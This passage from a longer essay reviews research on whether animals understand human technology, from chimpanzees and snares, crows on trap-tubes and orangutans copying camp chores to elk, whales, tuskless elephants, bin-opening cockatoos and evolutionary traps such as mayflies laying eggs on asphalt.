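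Chimpanzees could do everything that researchers have seen at Bossou without knowing that a person set the snare, let alone that the person wanted a cane rat. They could take snares for a harmful kind of plant. The observations clearly support the third grade, prediction, because the apes expect harm from a snare that has not yet harmed them. They also give fair support for a small part of the fourth grade, if the apes know which part of the snare does the harm. Researchers could test this with snares that have no spring, such as a noose hanging from an upright tree. A chimpanzee should ignore the noose if it has only learned to fear bent saplings, but not if it knows what a noose does.

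Bossou's chimpanzees have had very few snare injuries, which is surprising because they live so close to people who hunt with snares. At Sebitoli, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, researchers could recognise 72 chimpanzees individually in early 2013. Of these, 26 had deformities or scars from snares and eight had lost whole segments of limbs (Krief, Cibot and colleagues, 2014, *Wild Chimpanzees on the Edge*). At that rate, about four of the dozen chimpanzees living at Bossou in 2005 would have had snare injuries.

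Ohashi and Matsuzawa argue that the apes' own efforts must be part of the explanation. They may be, but the apes' two successes cannot have prevented many injuries, unless they had many more that the researchers missed. The ability to spot a snare and raise the alarm probably matters more. People have also helped. The authorities banned snares in the chimpanzees' core area at the end of 1989, after one had maimed a young female called Yunro, and the research team removes those it finds. Projeto GAP's *Africa: Snare removal program supports chimpanzee conservation* reports that researchers at Ngogo, another site in Kibale, started removing snares in 2011 and later produced the first statistical evidence that this helps chimpanzees. The difference between Bossou and Sebitoli is therefore weak evidence about what either community understands.

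Handling a snare also does not show that an ape recognises it. In 2011, bonobos at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, came across a duiker, a small antelope, alive in a snare. For about ten minutes they peered at it, shook nearby saplings and handled the snare's arched stick and vine, often jumping back when the duiker moved. Then they left it there. Hayashi, Ohashi and Ryu (2012), in *Responses toward a trapped animal by wild bonobos at Wamba*, thought the bonobos were more afraid of the duiker than of the snare. The bonobos saw what a snare does, but there is no sign that they learned anything about the device from it.

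### Tubes, ropes and weights

Daniel Povinelli, who doubts that apes reason about other minds, also doubts that they reason about physical causes. In *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000) he argued that chimpanzees are excellent at learning how visible things behave but know very little, if anything, about invisible causes such as gravity and force. A chimpanzee may know how hard a particular stone is to lift without having a general idea of weight that it could also use to predict what the stone will do to a nut.

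Povinelli's evidence came from years of work with seven captive chimpanzees. *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (Povinelli, 2020) covers almost 60 experiments with them. Typically, the chimpanzees began a task as if they had no idea how it worked, got better with practice, and then had trouble with a new task that worked the same way but looked different.

The best-known task of this kind uses a trap-tube, a clear horizontal tube with food inside and a hole in its floor that leads to a small closed trap. The animal has to move the food out with a stick without letting it fall into the trap. The experimenter can then turn the tube upside down, which puts the trap on top, where food cannot fall into it. One of Povinelli's chimpanzees, Megan, learned to avoid the trap and went on avoiding it after the tube had been inverted. She seems to have been following a rule about holes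 rather than using any understanding of falling. But Francesco Silva and colleagues found that adult people also make such errors on these tasks. Avoiding a harmless trap has no penalty, so the mistake is weaker evidence about what Megan understood than it first seems.

New Caledonian crows, which make hooked tools in the wild, do better. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews experiments in which three of six crows learned to avoid the trap. These three still succeeded when the experimenters removed irrelevant features, such as a blue rim round the hole, and they passed the test with the inverted tube. They then solved a quite different-looking version on a table, where they had to avoid pulling food into a hole, a step that apes often struggle with.

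Then the experimenters gave the crows a tube with two holes, only one of which had a base. Food would stay in that hole and drop straight through the other. The crows failed the test. They had apparently learned that food is lost when it meets a hole, and did not work out that the base now mattered. An animal that knew why food disappears into holes should have found this easy.

Crows showed a similar limit with weight. Crows that had pushed down a small platform with their beaks to release food went on to drop stones on it when it was out of reach. Some also tried to drop a feather, which casts doubt on whether they understood force. Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?*, then offered crows a choice between objects heavy enough to work the platform and objects that were far too light. The crows that solved the task showed no preference. They seem to have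 known that an object had to touch the platform, but not that it had to push the platform down.

*New Caledonian crows infer the weight of objects from observing their movements* (2019) reports that these birds can judge how heavy an object is by watching it move in a breeze. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014), they dropped stones into a tube of water to raise floating food, as in Aesop's fable. They preferred water-filled tubes to sand-filled ones, sinking objects to floating ones, and solid objects to hollow ones. They failed when they had to consider how wide the tube was, or when the tube was U-shaped and the water rose somewhere unexpected.

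Association alone does not easily explain how crows learned to choose tools in one experiment. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011), crows that dropped objects into water soon learned which objects worked, but they did not learn to choose the right objects when the link between object and reward was arbitrary. If the birds had only been tracking which objects went with food, the arbitrary version should have been just as easy.

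Povinelli no longer thinks tests like these could ever show that an animal understands unobservable causes. A rope test that he and Ty Henley published in 2020 illustrates why. A block carrying food had an upright peg on it, and the experimenter draped a rope round the peg so that both ends were near the chimpanzee. If the ends were tied together, pulling the rope anywhere would eventually bring the food. If they were untied, the chimpanzee had to hold both, or the free end would slide round the peg and out of reach.

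All seven chimpanzees succeeded every time with the loop. With the untied rope, only two got the food on the first trial and one on the second, although they had played with ropes every day for years. By the fourth trial, five had learned what to do. Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, were impressed, but they argue that even a perfect score from the start would not have settled whether the chimpanzees reason about force. An ape that reasons about force must also notice the visible facts, such as that pulling both ends together moves the block, and those facts are enough to explain what it does. On this view, success can never show that an animal has an idea of force, though repeated failure to transfer a skill might show that it lacks one.

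The argument is consistent, but it sets a very high standard for causal understanding. The ordinary test, whether an animal copes when the setup changes, is easier to meet. By that test the crows have partial causal understanding, because they passed the inverted tube and the table but failed the two holes. None of these results depends on whether they have a concept of gravity. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* likewise recommends studying an animal's errors and limits, because a powerful enough form of associative learning can explain success on the standard tasks.

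Laboratory failures also need careful interpretation, because the way a task is set up affects how well animals do. Apes do considerably better on the trap-tube when they can pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away, and chimpanzees learn to avoid a trap faster with their fingers than with a tool. Taylor currently sees no evidence that New Caledonian crows reason about unobservable mechanisms, but thinks it is too early to conclude that they can't. With devices that have a few visible parts, these birds reach the fourth grade in some cases but not others.

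### People as causes

Tim Urban writes that a chimpanzee could never understand that people built a skyscraper. To understand this, the chimpanzee would need to connect the building in front of it with people who are no longer there, which a crow working on a trap-tube doesn't have to do. Experimenters have tested only much simpler versions of this problem, with poor results.

To understand how human devices work, an animal needs to know, among other things, that people use their limbs to do things. *Do Chimpanzees Know What Others Can and Cannot Do?* (Vonk and Subiaul, 2009) found that chimpanzees seemed not to know this. When no other cues distinguished two people, the chimpanzees chose at chance between begging from one who could use their limbs to help and one who could not. This is odd, given how often they had been fed by hand, but they may never have needed to think about it because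 nearly everyone they meet has working arms.

Wild North Island robins in New Zealand seemed at first to do better. When they could steal food from either of two people, they tended to avoid the one whose limbs were visible, but only when the people also differed in other ways, such as apparent size or whether their faces were covered. Goumas and colleagues point out that the supposedly incapable person also needed to be both actually and visibly unable to approach.

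*New Caledonian crows reason about hidden causal agents* (Taylor, Miller and Gray, 2012) reports the most direct test of whether an animal blames an event on an unseen person. Eight crows had learned to get food from a box beside a hide, a screen big enough to conceal a person. To feed, a crow had to put its head where a stick from the hide could hit it. In the first set of trials, the crows watched a person enter the hide, the stick poke in and out, and the person leave. In the second set, the stick moved but nobody went in or came out. After the second set, the crows checked the hide more often before feeding and were more likely to give up. The researchers concluded that the crows took the person to be the cause of the movement, so they were less wary once the person had left than when whatever moved the stick might still be there.

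Critics soon found other explanations. All eight crows saw the trials in the same order, with the visible person first. Dymond, Haselgrove and McGregor (2013), in *Clever crows or unbalanced birds?*, argue that this fixed order makes the result impossible to interpret, because animals can become more nervous about an unpleasant thing the more often they meet it. The crows might therefore have checked the hide more in later trials regardless of what happened in them. The trials also differed in how many people the crows saw, where those people were and how the stick moved.

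Neeltje Boogert and colleagues raised a different objection. The crows may have taken the person's departure as an all-clear signal, as they could have taken a bell, without supposing that he had moved anything. Or they may have feared the person rather than the stick, and learned that a moving stick means someone is nearby. In that case, though, a crow would still be inferring a hidden person from the stick's movement.

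Taylor replied in *Clever crows may grasp hidden causes* (Servick, 2012) that the crows had judged the risk differently in the two situations, rather than simply labelling the stick or the person as dangerous. This answers one simple associative account, but it doesn't deal with the order of the trials.

A later experiment tried to deal with nearly all of these objections at once. O'Neill, Linder and colleagues (2021), in *New Caledonian Crows and Hidden Causal Agents Revisited*, tested 14 crows and used a motor to move the stick the same way every time. One group saw the trials in the original order and another in reverse. Others heard church bells instead of seeing a person, or saw a blinking light instead of the stick.

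The effect did not reappear. The eight crows in the first two groups checked the hide about eight times a minute after seeing a person leave and ten times a minute after seeing nobody. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Only four crows repeated the original procedure exactly, so O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their results neither support nor refute the claim. The bells and lights could only help to interpret an effect, so without one the experiment could explain little.

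By the age of ten months, human babies who see a toy fly out from behind a screen expect to find something like a hand there, and are surprised to find a toy train. No animal has reliably passed a comparable test with a person as the cause. Even a clear success by a crow would show only that it connects a person with a stick that moved half a minute ago, not that it connects people with a building or road whose makers left before it was born.

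### Fire and traffic

Wild animals often encounter large-scale processes that people set off, and some seem to know what will happen next. Jill Pruetz and Thomas LaDuke followed chimpanzees at Fongoli, in the savanna of Senegal, during two encounters with wildfires in 2006, in an area where people start many of the fires. The chimpanzees stayed calm, watched the flames and moved in anticipation of the fire's path. Pruetz and LaDuke took this to mean that the apes had a concept of how fire behaves. The researchers considered this understanding the first of three steps towards mastering fire, followed by learning to control it and then to start it.

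The observations support the third grade well but the fourth less well, because chimpanzees that meet fires every year could learn how flames usually move through dry grass without knowing that the grass fuels the fire. Watching what the apes do when a fire reaches ground that has already burned would help separate the two. A chimpanzee that knew fire needs fuel might go and stand there even if it had never seen a fire stop at such a place. Researchers can't set fires around wild apes to test this.

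*Street smarts*, a 2025 paper by the zoologist Vladimir Dinets, describes a Cooper's hawk in New Jersey that used a pedestrian-crossing signal to time its attacks. At a junction near Dinets's home, pressing the pedestrian button lengthened the red light and started a sound signal for blind people. The longer light made the queue of cars reach back to a small, dense tree. A family further along the street often ate outside, and their crumbs attracted sparrows and other small birds. When the signal sounded, the hawk flew to the tree and waited for the queue to grow. It then flew low along the pavement, with the cars between it and its prey, and crossed the street at the last moment to attack.

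The hawk apparently predicted from a sound that a line of cars would form and where it would end. It also needed to know where its prey was, since the cars blocked its own view of the birds too. This is impressive learning, but it requires little knowledge of traffic. The sound and the queue are connected by a button, a timer and drivers who obey a red light, and the hawk could ignore all of them. As long as the sound reliably precedes the queue, the hawk can predict the queue as well as a traffic engineer could. If the city changed the timer but kept the sound the same, the engineer would know at once what to expect, while the hawk would probably have to learn the new pattern through failed hunts.

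The evidence also comes from one hawk and one observer, although Dinets watched the hawk hunt this way several times. Single cases have misled people about birds and cars before, as with the nut-dropping crows that Daniel Cristol and colleagues studied. Carrion crows in Sendai, Japan, are better candidates for using cars as nutcrackers. Yoshiaki Nihei and Hiroyoshi Higuchi describe crows there putting walnuts on the road for cars to run over, a habit that seems to have begun near a driving school. If the crows are using cars this way, they predict what cars will do to nuts. But they could learn this from results alone, so it is not good evidence that they know why the nuts crack.

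Field and laboratory evidence conflict less than they seem to. Wild animals have years of practice with the things that matter to them, and observers see the finished skill but rarely the earlier failures. Laboratory animals usually face something unfamiliar and often get only a few attempts, so their failures are recorded. A chimpanzee that looks expert with a snare could therefore have the same kind of mind as one that fumbles with an untied rope. Laboratory evidence should still count for more in judging whether an animal knows how a device works, but for less in judging how well animals cope, since few will ever encounter test equipment such as a tube with two holes.

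### Copying the camp

The richest examples of animals using human technology come from Camp Leakey, in Indonesian Borneo, where former captive orangutans lived in the forest and mixed freely with the staff. Anne Russon and Biruté Galdikas reported in 1993 that the orangutans copied many of the chores they saw. Some hung up hammocks and got into them. Others weeded paths, washed clothes or tried to siphon fuel from a drum. Nobody had trained them to do these things, and often they got no food for doing them, so simple conditioning is a poor explanation. But the orangutans had spent years around people, and researchers couldn't know everything they had tried, or been rewarded for, while unobserved.

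An orangutan called Supinah tried to make a fire and failed, although she had most of the right objects and performed several of the right actions. She took a smouldering stick from the cooking area, got some kerosene in a cup and plunged the glowing end into it, which put the stick out. She also fanned the stick with a lid, as the cooks did with their fires.

A hammock is easier to copy because the parts that matter are visible. If it falls because the rope is loose, one can see why. Fire depends on kerosene burning as a vapour and on a stick getting enough air to keep glowing, and nobody can learn either fact by watching a cook. Supinah's attempt suggests that she knew which things go together in making a fire but not what each does. This is evidence against the fourth grade for fire, but her copying supports at least the second, since she told one human activity from another in some detail.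 It may also hint at the fifth. If she wanted flames, she knew what the cooks' routine was for, but she may simply have liked doing what cooks do.

Learning to use a device by watching requires turning what you saw into an action of your own, a step people hardly notice. In a 2014 experiment by Taylor and colleagues, two-year-olds who had seen one event go with another could come up with a new action to bring about the result. New Caledonian crows, though skilled with tools, could not. In National Geographic's *Intelligent crows flunk causality test but babies pass*, Taylor speculates that this ability to learn about causes by observation alone could be one reason for the success of the human species. Orangutans can clearly copy more of what they see than crows can. Two-year-olds can't light fires either, but a child at Camp Leakey who dipped a glowing stick in kerosene would have had someone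 to stop her or tell her what she was doing wrong.

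## How animals adjust to people without knowing why

Many animals become harder to kill with a rifle or a harpoon without understanding how the weapon works. An animal can learn to respond from its own experience or from other animals. Natural selection can also change a population, because people kill some kinds of individual more often than others and the survivors reproduce. None of these processes requires an animal to know what people are doing or what they want.

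### Learning from what happened last time

Psychologists often describe individual learning with a short formula, a simplified version of a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

V ← V + α(λ − V)

Suppose an elk hears a car door slam on a forest road. V is how strongly it expects a gunshot to follow, and λ is 1 if there is a shot and 0 if there isn't. The difference, λ − V, is the elk's error, and α is the fraction of that error it corrects each time. The arrow means the result becomes the new V.

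A young elk that has never heard a car door slam starts with V = 0. If α is 0.3 and a shot follows each of the first five slams, the first raises V by 0.3 × (1 − 0), to 0.30. The second adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.30), or 0.21, for a total of 0.51. The next three raise V to 0.66, 0.76 and 0.83. The elk learns most at the start, when it is most surprised. If the hunters then leave and only hikers slam doors, λ is 0, and V drops to 0.58 after one harmless slam and 0.41 after two.

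The formula has no term for a car, a hunter or a reason, so an elk that learned this way would learn just as fast if birdsong, rather than a car, came before the shots.

The formula also assumes that the elk survives each encounter. Only animals that the hunter missed, or that saw the shooting, can learn from it. If each encounter had a one in five chance of killing the elk, only about a third of elk would survive the five encounters in the example. Individual learning therefore works best against people who are bad at killing animals or who mostly just frighten them.

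### Elk, moose and the hunting season

Thurfjell, Ciuti and Boyce (2017), in *Learning from the mistakes of others*, tracked 49 female elk in western Canada with satellite collars, each over at least two hunting seasons. Hunters kill far more elk there than wolves and cougars do, but females become almost invulnerable to hunters after the age of nine or ten. This seems to be partly because careless elk die young and partly because individual elk learn. The researchers compared statistical models that fixed each elk's age at its capture with models that let it increase each year, and found that individual elk changed their behavior as they aged, which selection by hunters alone would not explain.

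As the elk got older, they moved less. They also used more steep ground during the hunting season and more forest near roads, but less forest elsewhere. Slowing down with age would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern on its own.

The elk also responded differently to different weapons. Bow hunters usually shoot from within 40 metres, while rifle hunters can shoot from 300. Older females moved onto rugged ground more in the bow season than in the rifle season. This makes sense, because rough ground makes it hard for a bow hunter to get close, while a slope may only make the elk easier for a rifle hunter to see from a distance. The stronger response to bow hunting is still a little surprising, since bow hunters took less than 4% of the elk that hunters killed. Thurfjell and colleagues suggest that elk may be better adapted to bow hunting because people have hunted with bows for thousands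 of years, but with high-powered rifles only for decades.

An elk can do all of this without a calendar, because the arrival of people with guns is enough of a signal. Boundaries could work the same way. If hunters shoot on only one side of a park boundary, an elk that learns by the formula will come to fear that side more. It may then cross to the other side when the season opens, without knowing anything about the regulations.

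Elk live in herds, so they have many chances to see another elk die. Moose mostly live alone, but a mother has her calf with her, and Swedish rules require hunters to shoot the calf first, so the mother can see it die and survive. Graf, Thurfjell and colleagues (2024), in *Naivety dies with the calf*, tracked 51 female moose in Sweden over ten years. In the three weeks of heaviest hunting, mothers that had lost a calf the year before stayed further from houses than mothers that had not. Later in the season they kept closer to forest. They also came nearer to roads at night, when hunting is not allowed.

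The moose evidence is weaker than the elk evidence. Graf and colleagues tested many measures of behaviour and highlighted differences whose standard errors did not overlap, a lenient criterion. Living among many hunters may also make a mother more likely both to lose calves and to avoid houses, even if neither causes the other. It is also not clear that anything the mothers learned helped their young survive. Single calves of older mothers survived no better than those of younger ones, though older mothers were more likely to keep twins alive through the season.

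### Moving into the night

Most people are active by day, so an animal can avoid many of them by waiting until dark. *The influence of human disturbance on wildlife nocturnality* (Gaynor, Hojnowski and colleagues, 2018) combined 76 studies of 62 mammal species on six continents. It compared the share of each species' activity that took place at night at places or times with more and less human disturbance. That share was on average 1.36 times as high under high disturbance, so an animal that would otherwise split its activity evenly between day and night would do 68% of it at night. The share was higher under high disturbance in 83% of the 141 comparisons.

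Mammals responded about as strongly to harmless activities such as hiking as they did to hunting. Gaynor and colleagues conclude that animals treat people as a threat even when they pose no direct risk. This is consistent with the finding that savanna animals ran from recordings of calm conversation. A species adapted to daylight that becomes more active at night to avoid people may feed and find its way less well, and may meet predators that hunt in the dark. Few researchers have measured these harms.

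A later study, *Mammal responses to global changes in human activity* (Burton, Beirne and colleagues, 2024), makes the shift look less universal. It used automatic cameras to compare periods with more and fewer people, before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Across 499 animal populations, the average change in night activity was close to zero. But in more developed areas, animals became about 19% more nocturnal when there were more people. The increase there was about twice as large for hunted animals as for others, so hunting evidently makes some difference.

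Both results can be right. The pandemic changed human activity for months, whereas many of the busy places in the earlier study had probably been busy for years, giving animals more time to learn and selection more time to work. If hunters keep shooting the animals that come out by day, the population will become more nocturnal even if no individual changes its habits.

### The whales and the whalers

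The most detailed case of wild animals apparently teaching each other to avoid people comes from the logbooks of nineteenth-century American whalers. The whalers searched for sperm whales from sailing ships, then rowed after them in small boats and threw harpoons by hand. They recorded the ship's position each day, whether they had seen sperm whales, and how many they had harpooned.

Whitehead, Smith and Rendell (2021), in *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*, analysed digitised logbooks from the North Pacific, where they could date the whalers' arrival fairly well. The logbooks covered 77,749 days of searching, with sperm whales in sight on 2,405 of them. For each of these days, the researchers calculated the time since the first sighting within 1,000 kilometres. The strike rate (whales struck per day with a sighting) fell by about 58% within the first few years and then levelled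 off.

The decline probably did not happen because the first crews to arrive were better at their job. When the early and later arrivals hunted in other oceans, they did about equally well, taking 0.80 and 0.77 whales per day with a sighting. A model in which whalers killed the easiest whales first produced too gradual a decline. Even that fit required about 2% of the whales to be so vulnerable that crews struck them every time, and any other whale to be struck less than 2% of the time.

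The remaining explanation is learning. If whales learned only from their own encounters or those of the family they lived with, the strike rate should again have fallen more slowly than it did, because the Pacific is large and encounters were rare. The sighting rate estimated by Whitehead and colleagues implies that any given group met whalers about once every nine years. At that rate, only about a quarter of the whales would have encountered whalers after 2.4 years, by which time most of the fall had happened.

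Female sperm whales and their young live in family units of about ten, and two units often travel together for a week or two. The researchers therefore modelled groups in which both units behaved as if experienced when either had met whalers before. After 2.4 years, about 43% of groups would have included a unit that had met whalers. This model fitted the logbooks best, explaining about 40% of the variation in strike rate, compared with 28% for each of the other two models. It is also physically plausible, because a hunt could last for hours and sperm whales can probably coordinate by sound over several kilometres.

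Nobody saw one whale learn from another, however, and the whole case rests on the shape of a curve. Whitehead and colleagues accept that a combination of the explanations they rejected might also produce a steep fall, so the question mark in their title seems appropriate.

The whales may not have needed to learn anything complicated. Before the whalers came, their worst enemy was the killer whale, and they defend themselves against it by gathering in a slow group at the surface and fighting back with their jaws and tails. This made them easy targets for men with harpoons in rowing boats, so giving it up would have saved many of them. The whalers also wrote that whales warned each other, attacked the boats, or fled, especially upwind, where a boat under sail or oars has trouble following.

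These defences did not save the whales in the twentieth century. By then whalers had engine-powered catcher boats, which could chase a whale in any direction whatever the wind, and cannon that fired explosive harpoons. A whale could still dive, but it had to come up to breathe, and a fast boat could be close by when it did. This explanation is based on how the boats worked, because the logbook study covers only the earlier period. According to Eguiguren, Avila and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating cultural dimensions in sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) conservation*, intensive whaling in that century is the reason there are still fewer than half as many sperm whales as there were three generations ago. These losses don't necessarily mean the whales failed to learn, since there may have been no effective defence to learn.

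Industrial whaling may also have damaged the whales' ability to learn from each other. In the eastern tropical Pacific, sperm whales kept reproducing slowly for 15 years after the 1986 moratorium on commercial whaling. Eguiguren and colleagues describe a hypothesis that this was partly because whalers had killed the older animals that knew the most. If so, social learning is most at risk when animals most need it, while people are killing them quickly and in large numbers.

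### Elephants without tusks

Selection can adapt a population to people even when no animal learns anything. During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, armies on both sides killed elephants in Gorongosa National Park for their ivory. Censuses counted 2,542 elephants in 1972 and 242 in 2000. Some female elephants there had never grown tusks, and poachers had little reason to shoot them.

Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants*, compared old video footage with recent sightings. The share of females without tusks had risen from 18.5% before the war to 50.9% among the survivors. A trait can become common by chance when a population shrinks this much, so the researchers simulated the same decline with tusked and tuskless females equally likely to survive, and an increase this large almost never occurred.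 They estimated that tuskless females were about five times as likely to survive the 28 years between the censuses.

This counts as evolution only if the survivors pass the trait on. Among females born after the war, 33% had no tusks, a smaller share than among the survivors but well above the prewar level. The pattern in families suggests that a gene on the X chromosome is mainly responsible. A female with one copy grows no tusks, while a male that inherits it apparently dies before birth. About two-thirds of the young calves of tuskless mothers were female, which is consistent with this explanation. The exact genetic mechanism is still uncertain.

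Tusklessness addressed the poachers' motive more directly than anything the elk or whales did, because it removed the reason for killing the animal. But no elephant had to know that people valued ivory. Nearly a fifth of the females were already tuskless, so selection could favor a trait that already existed. If they had all had tusks, the change would probably have required a rare mutation while the population was losing nine-tenths of its members.

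Tusklessness is also hard to reverse. An elk's fear of car doors fades after a few of them do it no harm, but a female elephant born without tusks in peacetime will never grow them, and she is likely to lose half of her sons.

### Sydney's bins

People can also be a source of food. In Sydney, large white parrots called sulphur-crested cockatoos have learned to open household rubbish bins and eat from them. For *Innovation and geographic spread of a complex foraging culture*, Klump, Martin and colleagues (2021) asked residents in 2018 and 2019 whether they had seen this. Residents had seen it in only three suburbs before 2018, but in 44 by late 2019.

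The habit tended to appear next in suburbs close to those that already had it, as one would expect if cockatoos copied each other. In the researchers' best model, social learning accounted for about 94% of the spread between suburbs. Birds in one northern suburb seem to have invented the habit separately, and it then spread from there too. The birds also used different techniques. Some held the lid by its handle with the beak, for example, while others held the rim with beak and foot. Birds from distant sites differed more in their methods than birds from nearby ones.

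Opening a bin is hard for a cockatoo. At one site where Klump and colleagues had marked most of the birds, 9 of 114 identifiable cockatoos could do it and another 27 had tried and failed. Most of the successful birds were males, perhaps because males are heavier, or because dominant males keep the others away from the bins. But one skilled bird can open bins all along a street.

Householders have responded with countermeasures of their own. Hahn, McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Social information about others' affective states in a human‐altered world*, mention that this could become an "innovation arms race". In such a race, both sides can copy their neighbours. A householder might put a brick on the lid, and a cockatoo might learn to push it off. The householder has one large advantage, which is knowing what the cockatoo is after. He can think of a lock before any bird has beaten the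 brick, while the bird has to wait until there is a lock to try. (The cockatoo is helped by the fact that a bin must still open easily for the people who empty it.)

### Who changes faster

An elk may start to change its behaviour after a few frightening encounters, but it seems to take most of a decade to become very hard to shoot. The whales' defences spread over a large region in two or three years, and bin-opening reached 41 more suburbs in about two years. In Gorongosa, selection made tusklessness common during a 15-year war, which is extremely fast for elephants, but this required enormous losses. Hahn and colleagues think natural selection is often too slow for the changes people make, and that the animals that cope do so mostly through flexible behaviour.

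People can change their methods faster than any of these, sometimes with a single decision. In 1995, managers extended the sablefish season in the Gulf of Alaska to eight months, after it had become as short as ten days in some years. Sperm whales there had occasionally taken fish off fishing lines since the 1970s, and reports of this rose sharply from 1996. Schakner, Lunsford and colleagues (2014), in *Using Models of Social Transmission to Examine the Spread of Longline Depredation*, found that the habit then spread at about 81 kilometres a year. They call their evidence of social learning circumstantial, partly because they could not track individual whales. However the habit spread, the whales adjusted easily to the abrupt change because it gave them more of a food source that some of them already knew how to use.

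So how fast people change what they do matters less than whether the change defeats the responses animals already have. Forest hides an elk from a hunter with a bow, an old rifle or a new one. Coming out at night helps animals avoid both hunters and hikers, at least until someone uses a thermal sight. Fleeing upwind worked for whales only while whalers depended on the wind.

Animals tend to adjust when people keep using one method for longer than the animals take to learn it, and when enough of them survive to pass the lesson on. They also need an effective response they are able to make, and a signal to learn from, which many human changes don't provide. Social learning can make things worse if a group sticks to its traditions. Eguiguren and colleagues give the example of a population of killer whales in the north-east Pacific that learn from each other to prefer Chinook salmon. The whales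 have kept this preference as the salmon have become scarce, although they could eat other prey, and the whales' numbers have fallen.

Knowing why would help animals most when people change their methods. A whale that knew why fleeing upwind had worked could have guessed, on first meeting a boat with an engine, that it would not work again. Without that knowledge, it would have had to find out by being chased, and few whales would have survived the explosive harpoons to use what they learned.

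## Human changes that animals cannot detect or misread

An elk can learn to fear the slam of a car door because gunshots tend to follow it and the elk often survives them. Many human changes give animals no such warning to learn from. An animal may not sense the change at all, or it may see the danger without treating it as dangerous. It may also respond to a misleading sign and harm itself by doing what worked for its ancestors. In these cases, the animal lacks the ability to detect the activity, distinguish it from others or predict it. These abilities are more basic than understanding how the activity works or what it is for.

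### Prey that does not flee

Biologists call animals naive prey if they do not respond to a predator because neither they nor their ancestors have met one like it. Most of the famous examples live on remote islands, which large mammals rarely reach without human help. Darwin remarked on how tame such animals were, but the evidence was largely anecdotal until *Island tameness* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014) compared records from 66 lizard species of how close a walking researcher could get before a lizard ran. Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and people could get closer still on islands further from the mainland. Fleeing uses energy and takes time away from feeding, so where there are few predators, selection should favour animals that stay where they are.

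The marine iguanas of the Galápagos lived almost without predators for at least five million years, until cats and dogs reached some of the islands about 150 years ago. *Too mellow for our predatory world* (Max Planck Society, 2006) describes how Thomas Rödl and colleagues tested the iguanas' response to people. A researcher chased an iguana for 15 minutes by repeatedly walking up to it until it moved away, then caught it and measured the stress hormone corticosterone in its blood. Iguanas with no experience of predators let a person come within one or two metres, and the chase did not raise their corticosterone level.

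Experience changed this, but not enough. Iguanas that lived with many cats and dogs had a hormone response as soon as the chase began. At sites with moderate danger, only capture produced a hormone response, and iguanas fled from further away after being caught. The researchers caught some individuals six times in four weeks, but the iguanas' flight distance was still about a tenth of what they would have needed to escape a dog.

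Vitousek, Romero and colleagues (2010), in a paper also called *Island tameness*, measured heart rate instead. The iguanas' hearts sped up when a native hawk approached, whether or not they moved. When a person approached, they moved away but their hearts did not speed up, even if people had caught them before. Naive iguanas injected with adrenaline immediately fled from further away, so they are able to escape sooner, but the sight of a person does not trigger this response. Goumas and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that island animals may find it hard to learn about new predators. The heart-rate results support this, but the hormone response recovered in the other study, so the iguanas evidently learn something about people, though not enough to save them.

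Island animals are not always tame. When researchers chased lizards on seven islands, 58% escaped, compared with 14% on the nearby peninsula. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* raises the possibility in its subtitle that this difference is a sign that scientists have collected too many specimens on the islands.

The dodo is the usual example of an animal that died out because it trusted people. Dutch sailors first described it in 1598, and it was extinct by 1693 at the latest. But *Bone histology sheds new light on the ecology of the dodo* attributes its extinction mainly to the mammals that people brought to Mauritius, especially monkeys, deer, pigs and rats, rather than to hunting. If this is right, running from sailors would probably have helped dodos little, because the mammals could still have reached their eggs on the ground. Nobody attributes the island's snail extinctions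 to trust in people, yet Mauritius has lost 34% of its native snail species, along with 41% of its birds and 53% of its reptiles, according to *Mauritian snail shells show evidence of extinct predators*.

An animal may also be able to learn that something is dangerous but die before it gets the chance. The northern quoll, a small Australian marsupial, attacks large, poisonous cane toads, which people introduced, and its first toad often kills it. The planigale, a much smaller marsupial, can survive eating a small toad, and it then avoids toads. Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, describe how researchers gave quolls small dead toads coated with a drug that causes nausea, so that the quolls could survive their first toad and learn from it. After their release, the quolls avoided live toads.

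### Evolutionary traps

A toad looks like food to a quoll. This is an example of an evolutionary trap, in which a cue that once led animals to good choices now leads them to harmful ones. Animals cannot directly measure how many young they will raise at a site or how nourishing an object is, so they rely on something easier to sense that used to accompany these benefits, such as a colour, a smell or the presence of other animals. People can produce the cue without the benefit, or remove the benefit and leave the cue. Greggor and colleagues give the example of an Australian beetle that is attracted to beer bottles because their colour and contours resemble those of a mate.

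Adult mayflies live only briefly and normally lay their eggs on water. Near Budapest, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics watched six species lay them on an asphalt road beside a mountain creek (*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, 1998). A female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all the eggs laid on the asphalt die. The road was dry, so the mayflies were not mistaking the shine of wet asphalt for water, as entomologists had suggested. Mayflies also do not normally lay eggs on landmarks, which counts against another suggestion, that they used roads as landmarks for gathering.

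The researchers put sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a patch ten centimetres square in 30 seconds. At the busiest moment, 166 landed on shiny black plastic and none on shiny white plastic or aluminium foil. In another test, 160 landed on the black plastic and none on matt black cloth, so neither shininess nor darkness alone attracted them. Black plastic, smooth asphalt and water all reflect strongly horizontally polarised light, which means that its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Mayflies use this light to find water, which worked well when the main other surfaces that reflected it were natural tar pits.

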